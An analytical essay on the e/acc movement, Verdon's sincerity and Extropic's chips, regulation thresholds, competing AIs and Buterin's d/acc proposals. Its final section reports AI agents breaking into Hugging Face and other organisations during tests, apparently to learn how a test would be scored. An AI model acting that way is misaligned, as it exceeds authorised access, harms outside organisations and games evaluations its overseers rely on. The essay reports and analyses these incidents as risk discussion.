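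Verdon's line "If you knew what I was building, you'd try to ban it" was also good advertising, because it made the product sound powerful and forbidden without revealing what it was. The prediction now looks wrong, since the government has offered to help pay for the chips.

The persona has brought the company attention. Fridman talked to Verdon for nearly three hours before Extropic had a chip to show. When the company presented its first hardware, e/acc's co-founder Jayden devoted an "emergency" episode of Members of Technical Staff to it. An episode of the journalist Ashlee Vance's podcast Core Memory began with Extropic and moved on to e/acc. Its notes described Verdon as "something of an engineer philosopher" and advised listeners bored by thermodynamic computing to skip ahead to the philosophy.

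Event organisers have used the connection too. Deep Tech Week's *Gil Verdon*, an unsigned biography, credits him with having "leveraged his viral persona to attract talent and hype". A second page from the same organiser, *Beff Jezos*, lists the pseudonym as the founder of Extropic. The first page isn't useful evidence of recruitment through e/acc because it doesn't name an engineer who joined the company for that reason. Extropic described its early team as part of a "scientific exodus from quantum computing", and its chief technology officer had worked with Verdon on TensorFlow Quantum, so he seems to have found at least some of his senior staff through his old profession.

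More evidence is available about investors. Extropic's announcement names eight firms and 15 individuals who invested in its first large funding round, including Garry Tan and Tobi Lütke, whom LittleSis had also listed. Three of the 15 have some documented link to e/acc. Tan put the label in his profile, and Chris Prucha of Notion had taken an interest in the movement. The third is Balaji Srinivasan, whose idea of "network states" (communities that form online and then seek territory and recognition) Jezos and bayeslord had praised in a footnote to the *Notes*. The movement may have helped Verdon reach these people.

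It was probably not the main reason for the funding. Several of the other individuals ran AI companies, such as Cohere and Perplexity, that would benefit from cheaper computing. Kindred Ventures, which led the round, has no known tie to e/acc. The team also included someone who had led quantum architecture work at both Amazon and IBM, which would appeal to investors who didn't know of Jezos. Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder is the movement's richest supporter, isn't among the firms named, though the announcement also mentions "several others".

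The larger problem for the branding explanation is that for about 19 months, from May 2022 to December 2023, Verdon hid from the public that the man behind Jezos ran a chip company. Someone who designed a philosophy to sell chips would have been eager to mention them. The company, Extropic, was first called Qyber, according to BetaKit. Verdon told Fridman that he had wanted people to judge his ideas apart from his job and past achievements, and that the article had forced Extropic to announce itself sooner than planned. He could still have revealed himself privately to investors or engineers who liked the account, and outsiders can't tell how often he did.

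So the persona seems to have become a brand later. The article may also have helped it grow, since the account went from about 50,000 followers to the 67,100 that Santiago Cortés counted shortly afterwards.

The brand also has drawbacks. Reason mentions detractors who call Jezos "unhinged" and "absolutely toxic for the AI discourse". Fortune quotes the columnist Ezra Klein, who warned that treating so much of society with contempt would "turn people against the politics and policies of growth". As marketing, it would probably have been better for Verdon to keep the memes and drop the claims about biology.

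Some promotional material is consistent with that advice. The speaker biography from the 2025 RAISE Summit describes e/acc as a "techno-progressive movement" concerned with technology's impact on society. Lonsdale introduced it as a "cultural counterforce" to degrowth and doom. *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), an Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is billed as a discussion of concentrated power and open source. None of these descriptions mentions posthuman successors. Branding explains such descriptions well, but not why Verdon keeps making the claims they omit.

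### Cost, audience and profit

Statements that could hurt the speaker are the most useful evidence, because a salesman or a joker has little reason to make them. The clearest example is Verdon's statement in the Manifold interview that people who stay biological and static would die out. The interview appeared in July 2026, the month Extropic announced its letter of intent with the Commerce Department, and an official or an investor could easily have objected to the remark. It had no obvious use in selling chips, and Verdon could have given Hsu a gentler answer without contradicting his earlier statements.

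The interview would be even stronger evidence of Verdon's sincerity if it had harmed him. Nobody seems to have withdrawn money over it, and he may have expected that, since his admirers like him partly because he says such things. Still, he took a small risk for no visible gain, and belief explains that better than branding does.

His consistency across audiences also suggests belief, though less strongly. He has given a libertarian magazine, a popular podcast and a professor of physics much the same account of where progress comes from. In Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, an article for computing professionals, he explained only that physical noise can be used "to execute certain algorithms". Leaving out the future of consciousness there proves little, because a sincere believer asked about circuits would also talk about circuits. It would be more damaging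 if he told one audience that humans must always come first and another that they need not, but he doesn't do this in the long interviews. Companies also value a consistent message, so his consistency is better evidence against a string of pranks than against branding.

Choices between doctrine and profit should best show whether adherents believe in e/acc, but they are hard to find because the doctrine itself favours profit. Verdon told Fridman that people who invest well earn more capital to invest, which he compared to a vote in which those with a larger stake have a larger say. He also prefers companies to non-profits because a company can sustain itself. If profit is a sign that someone is serving civilisation, a believer should nearly always choose the more profitable option, as would someone who only wants to be rich.

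Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, objects to this feature. She argues that e/acc can justify "nearly any course of action" and that it suits wealthy people who want to excuse choices they have already made. To her, the references to physics seem designed to appeal to technologists who trust whatever sounds scientific. She is right that such a convenient belief deserves extra scrutiny, but people can hold convenient beliefs sincerely. A merchant may sincerely believe that God rewards the righteous with wealth, and a profitable year may strengthen that belief.

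The test is difficult to apply in practice. Extropic, for example, has both ideological and commercial reasons to give away its open-source software, THRML and Torx. Verdon wants everyone to have access to AI tools, so giving the software away fits the doctrine. But Extropic also hopes to sell chips, and programmers who learn its software are more likely to buy them. The company compares THRML to CUDA, Nvidia's free programming platform, which has helped to tie a generation of researchers to Nvidia's hardware.

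The federal money is a better case, because Verdon put the company's interests first when they conflicted with his call for a separation of AI and state.

If Extropic's chips work, Verdon may face a sharper test of his sincerity. Suppose one large AI laboratory offered to buy every chip the company could make for five years, on condition that nobody else received any. The deal would delight Extropic's investors, but it would also concentrate computing power in a single organisation, which Verdon says he fears more than almost anything. Refusing it would be strong evidence that he means what he says about decentralisation, but weaker evidence about his views on biology.

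### Founders, investors and followers

For Verdon, the evidence fits a mixture of doctrine, provocation and branding that has changed over time. He seems to have believed the core of the doctrine from the start and to have exaggerated it on purpose. His company then benefited from the fame, mostly after December 2023. His belief probably affects how he describes the chips more than how he designs them, since the engineering makes sense without it.

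Among the other founders, bayeslord signed the *Notes* but has stayed anonymous, so he can't easily use the movement to build a reputation under his own name. Branding explains little about his involvement, which more likely comes from some mixture of conviction and enjoyment. Jayden went on to host a satirical podcast, which fits provocation better than doctrine, though a satirist can also have convictions.

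The doctrine explains investors' behavior less well. Adding "e/acc" to a profile is easy, and it lets an investor show founders looking for money that he is on their side. Marc Andreessen went further by writing a manifesto, but he left out the claims about biology. White's explanation fits this group best. She thinks Andreessen's futuristic language conceals a wish to return to a time when people admired technology founders without question and little stood between him and large profits. That may be unfair to him as a person, but it is enough to explain what he has funded.

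Most people who used the label had no company to promote and had written no doctrine. Santiago Cortés counted at least seven variants of it and thought that many ordinary users hoped to associate themselves with people like Andreessen and Tan. She quoted the design lecturer Ruby Justice Thelot as saying that such labels provide an "identity wrapper" and a common enemy. For these followers, e/acc may have been more a sign of group membership than a philosophy.

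Verdon encourages this looseness. He described e/acc to Fridman as a "very thin cultural framework" that people could copy and alter, as programmers do with open-source code. He sees Buterin's version, d/acc, as an attempt to find a middle way between e/acc and AI safety. Followers can therefore accept that societies need to keep adapting but reject everything in the *Notes* about leaving biology behind. They can also take literally something that Verdon posted partly for fun, because when they can't tell whether a post is serious, they have to decide for themselves.

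## Whether the gap makes the movement less dangerous

An AI disaster would not require anyone to want one, so the fact that no known adherent has built an AI to harm people does not show that e/acc's talk of posthuman successors is harmless. In the 1920s, chemists at General Motors added lead to petrol only to stop engines from knocking, but the exhaust harmed children's brains around the world for decades. A developer trying to make something useful could likewise produce unaligned AI.

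Critics of e/acc argue that the movement makes accidents more likely by spreading contempt for caution and weakening the rules. They rarely claim that Verdon or Andreessen is building a weapon. Extropic could add to the risk of accidents by making computing cheaper.

### Contempt for caution and weaker rules

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, distinguishes between our species disappearing and our species disappearing without leaving successors. In *"Effective Accelerationism" and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (2023), Torres argued that adherents and the effective altruists they mock want much the same future in space, and disagree mainly about how likely AI is to ruin it. Indifference to human extinction can be dangerous even in someone who builds nothing hostile, because a person who minds only extinction without successors has less reason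 to stop work on a system that might replace us. This applies to Verdon more than to Andreessen, who would count either event as a disaster.

Much of Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint is about how adherents argue. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* he objects to their habit of asking whether someone is for acceleration or a "decel". He points out that most people who fear extinction from AI, himself included, strongly favour nuclear power and nearly every other new technology. In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* he describes Jezos as fairly reasonable during the debate and much nastier in his posts afterwards. Leahy had said that society must set limits on competition and ultimately back them with force, as it does with any law. Jezos later accused him on Twitter of calling for violence.

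Jokes could plausibly cause an accident by discouraging people from raising concerns. An engineer who wants to delay a new model's release by a month to investigate an odd test result, for example, may keep quiet if her colleagues use "decel" as an insult. This effect is hard to measure, and deadlines and rival companies would put pressure on her even if nobody had heard of e/acc. The contempt could also backfire. Mowshowitz wrote that "the whole thing is almost designed to generate a backlash", and a backlash could bring stricter rules than the movement's opponents could have won by themselves.

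Fatalism may discourage caution as well. A commenter in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, complains that when adherents are told the universe's tendencies are not automatically good, they reply that fighting the universe is pointless. The commenter is hostile and may have met unusually stubborn adherents. But anyone who believed this would see little use in precautions.

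In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues trace the danger to the economy in which companies develop AI. They draw on post-growth economics, whose supporters think rich countries should stop treating growth in national income as a goal. They worry most about e/acc's "blind faith in markets". They argue that companies will neglect safety because competition rewards speed and profit.

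O'Neill and colleagues are right about the incentive. A company that spends six extra months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and an accident may hurt people who never bought anything from either. Verdon's answer, that customers will avoid unreliable AI, does nothing for those people unless the courts can make someone pay. But O'Neill and colleagues also warn that in a growth-driven economy "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". That doesn't follow, since an airline that wants to grow still programs its autopilots to hold a course.

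The movement is probably only a little to blame for weaker rules. The industry's lobbying has had mixed results, and most of the donors had commercial reasons to pay for it. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes Andreessen's manifesto as a formal statement of a view already popular with technology executives and posters such as Jezos. Those executives would still oppose regulation if the posters stopped posting.

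Extropic could weaken a rule without lobbying. SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act both define their thresholds as a number of arithmetic operations, and a pbit settling on 0 or 1 does not clearly count as one. A developer who trained a large model partly on Extropic's chips might therefore stay below the threshold. Legislators who noticed the problem could fix it by deciding how many samples count as one operation.

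### How much Extropic could add

Cheaper computing is the one route to harm that runs directly through Verdon's company. Extropic's most ambitious claim is a 10,000-fold energy saving, a figure that comes mostly from simulations of a small image generator. Suppose the claim is true for some share f of an AI system's energy use, and that the rest stays on ordinary chips. The system's total energy use would then fall by a factor of:

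1 / ((1 − f) + f / 10,000)

The part that moves shrinks almost to nothing, so the part that stays behind soon accounts for nearly all the energy.

The savings matter for safety if developers use them for more computing. O'Neill and colleagues expect this in general, writing that when a factory becomes more efficient, "we don't just bank the savings", and its owners produce more. They also report that the computing used to train leading AI models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. The last column of the table uses that rate to convert each saving into months of ordinary growth, assuming that developers use as much electricity as before.

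| Share moved (f) | Energy use falls by a factor of | Equivalent growth in computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | Less than 1 month |
| 50% | 2 | 5 to 6 months |
| 90% | 10 | 17 to 20 months |

In the last row, Extropic would bring AI forward by a year and a half if computing were the only thing holding it back. Dario Amodei hopes to gain about that much time for safety research by slowing down. In the first row, Extropic's effect would be too small to notice.

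The total saving depends far more on f, the share of energy use moved to the new chips, than on whether the chips are 10,000 times as efficient. If they were only 100 times as efficient, moving 90 per cent of the energy use would still cut the total by a factor of about 9. Nobody knows what f will be, but it is practically zero now because Z1 is not yet on sale. In Extropic's own design for a language model, the digital helper chip uses nearly all the energy. Z1 is also better at drawing many samples from one model than at the constant changes that training requires, so a saving might make existing AI cheaper to run without making the next generation arrive sooner.

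Cheaper electricity wouldn't make computing much cheaper, either. An Nvidia H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws a little over a kilowatt. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about 12 cents an hour, while the chip rents for roughly $2 an hour. Halving the energy used would save the customer 3 per cent. It would matter much more to a company that had the money for chips but could not get enough power from the grid.

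Safety researchers also need computing power, and cheaper chips would let them run more tests. If everyone gained equally, safety research might keep pace with the systems it studies. But researchers would still have less time for the work that depends on people thinking.

### The case for many competing AIs

Adherents can reply that the critics compare acceleration with an imaginary slowdown run by wise people, in which nothing else changes. Whoever enforced a slowdown would need to control the chips or the laboratories. They would then have the most powerful technology in the world and the right to deny it to everyone else, and nobody would be strong enough to correct them if they were mistaken or corrupt. When many companies and individuals have AI of similar strength, the rest can resist any one that misbehaves.

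Verdon presented much of this case on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that some leaders of large technology companies were good people, but that a central power structure becomes a target for anyone who wants to take it over. His example was OpenAI, which a few board members nearly brought down in November 2023. His remedy was to keep open-source AI close behind the best private systems. "You don't have to trust any one party too much," he said of competition, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral as companies that kept one another in check.

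This fear may explain more of the movement's support than successionism does. A commenter in *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers AI successionists a small and rather wacky group. The commenter expects most of e/acc's strength to come from people who think an AI loyal to those now in power would do more harm than one with no alignment beyond its initial training on human writing. People with that view have reason to oppose some safety work even if they care a great deal about human survival.

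Delay also causes deaths, as Andreessen argued, and adherents can fairly ask critics to weigh those deaths against a danger that nobody can measure precisely.

Whether competition would work as a safeguard depends partly on how AI grows. Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin, explained the problem on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Suppose one company's AI is 25 per cent better than its rival's on some measure. If both double every year, the lead stays at 25 per cent. But if AI speeds up AI research, each system's growth rate may rise in proportion to how good it already is. In that case, the leader will be 50 per cent ahead by the time it has doubled, and three and a half times as good as its rival by the time it has improved tenfold. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that gives one developer 100 times more computing power.

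Verdon told Fridman that he did not believe in such a take-off and expected "just one big exponential". If he is right, competitors have a good chance of staying close. If growth speeds up, the competition he relies on may produce the single winner he fears.

Rivals also have to be independent. Fridman raised the possibility of one person controlling swarms of bots, which he compared to the sheep in *Animal Farm*. Verdon suggested that platforms should certify human accounts and clearly label bots. This would help people judge what they read, but it would not make the bots independent of one another. Companies that train on similar data with similar methods may also build systems with the same faults, so even a large number of systems could fail together.

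Even independent AIs may be unable to stop some attacks. If someone released an engineered virus, other people's AIs could help design a vaccine, but many people would fall ill before anyone could make and distribute it. Competition protects people better where defenders have the advantage, and Buterin proposes giving defenders that advantage.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, accepts much of the accelerationists' case. He uses a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which the two world wars are dips in a long rise, and concludes that even a decade's delay in technology can be extremely harmful. But he thinks that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that people pursuing profit will not automatically choose them. He considers AI different enough from earlier inventions to need special care.

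He calls his alternative d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025) adds "democratic". Developers would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. He divides these into protection against physical attack, disease, computer intrusion and false information. Better air filters and faster vaccines, for example, would help against any virus, whether it came from a laboratory, a terrorist or a bat. He compares the aim to turning open steppe, where conquerors thrive, into mountains, which help people who want to be left alone.

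People can support this approach without agreeing on how likely AI is to kill everyone, because secure software and clean indoor air would be worth having even if AI turned out to be safe. But many tools can be used for both attack and defense. A program that finds faults in software helps the owner repair them and an attacker exploit them, so its developer also has to think about who gets it first. Extropic's chips are even harder to classify, since they could run a model of a new vaccine or of a new virus.

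Better defences might also fail against an AI much cleverer than their designers, and by 2025 Buterin was considering ways to slow AI down. According to Coinlive, he proposed making users, deployers and developers liable for harm. Verdon also supports liability, but he told Fridman only that deployers should bear it. Buterin also proposed a "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years in an emergency, which Verdon would find much harder to accept.

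One critic called the pause naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be "a daunting task", but said nearly every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI was difficult. Under his design, large AI chips could keep running only with regular permission from several international bodies. That permission would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to switch off a single rival. This partly answers Verdon's fear of central control, though the design would still depend on those bodies to act honestly.

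Extropic's work could make such a pause harder to enforce. If the pause limited electricity, the tenfold saving at f = 90 per cent would restore all the computing lost to a 90 per cent cut. If it limited Nvidia's chips by name, developers could turn to Extropic's. The inspectors would have to know about thermodynamic chips and include them from the start.

Buterin and Verdon debated these questions in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). Despite their different labels, both fear a world in which one company or government controls the best AI. According to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Buterin compared such control to a nuclear monopoly, while Verdon argued that broad competition spreads power faster than any regulation can concentrate it. They differ over whether anyone can steer acceleration. Buterin has continued to argue that people should steer it, and in 2026 he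 rejected a suggestion that he "work on AGI" on the grounds that it would speed up AI in no particular direction, according to Erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*.

Buterin's standard leads to the question of how much of adherents' money goes to things that protect people, which is more useful than asking whether they are hostile. By that standard, a chip company with no safety programme does little good, even if its founder wishes everybody well.

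### Laboratories that fear catastrophe

The opposite mismatch has already done harm. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) found that a swarm of the company's own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how a test they were taking would be scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three other organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

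The heads of both companies have long said they fear a catastrophe, and in May 2023 Sam Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yet their companies built agents that attacked real organisations, while Verdon, who is at peace with unmodified humans dying out, built a chip that draws random numbers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most capable agents in the world, so accidents with capable agents are likely to happen there whatever the staff believe. Those accidents don't show that worrying about AI makes people dangerous. A fair test would compare the number of accidents there with the number at a laboratory that had equally capable models and was run by a convinced accelerationist. Extropic can't serve as that laboratory because its pbits can't break into computer systems as an agent can.

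The comparison shows that an attitude can be a poor guide to what someone builds, because much also depends on what they expect others to do. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone, and that somebody will build it anyway, may decide to build it first and carefully. An enthusiast who expects only good from AI will also build it, perhaps with the same engineers and chips. Fear may still be a better guide to a builder's precautions than to what they build, since it might lead them to test more thoroughly or stop sooner.

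The attack on Hugging Face is also relevant to Verdon's hope that many AIs will check one another. Hundreds of agents joined in, so having many AIs was not enough to prevent it. But those agents all came from one company, and Verdon was relying on rivals to check one another.

A condition stated in advance is more informative than a general attitude. When Verdon told Leahy that it was "far too early" for some of the policies they were discussing, Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a sympathetic commentary, calls this a terrible argument but answers it anyway. It says that if developers trained an AI to collect diamonds in Minecraft and it hacked the computer it was running on instead, "we'd probably need to slow down and figure that out". Agents that break into another company to find out how a test is scored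 come very close to meeting that condition. An adherent who accepted the condition in 2024 would have had good reason to support a slowdown by August 2026.
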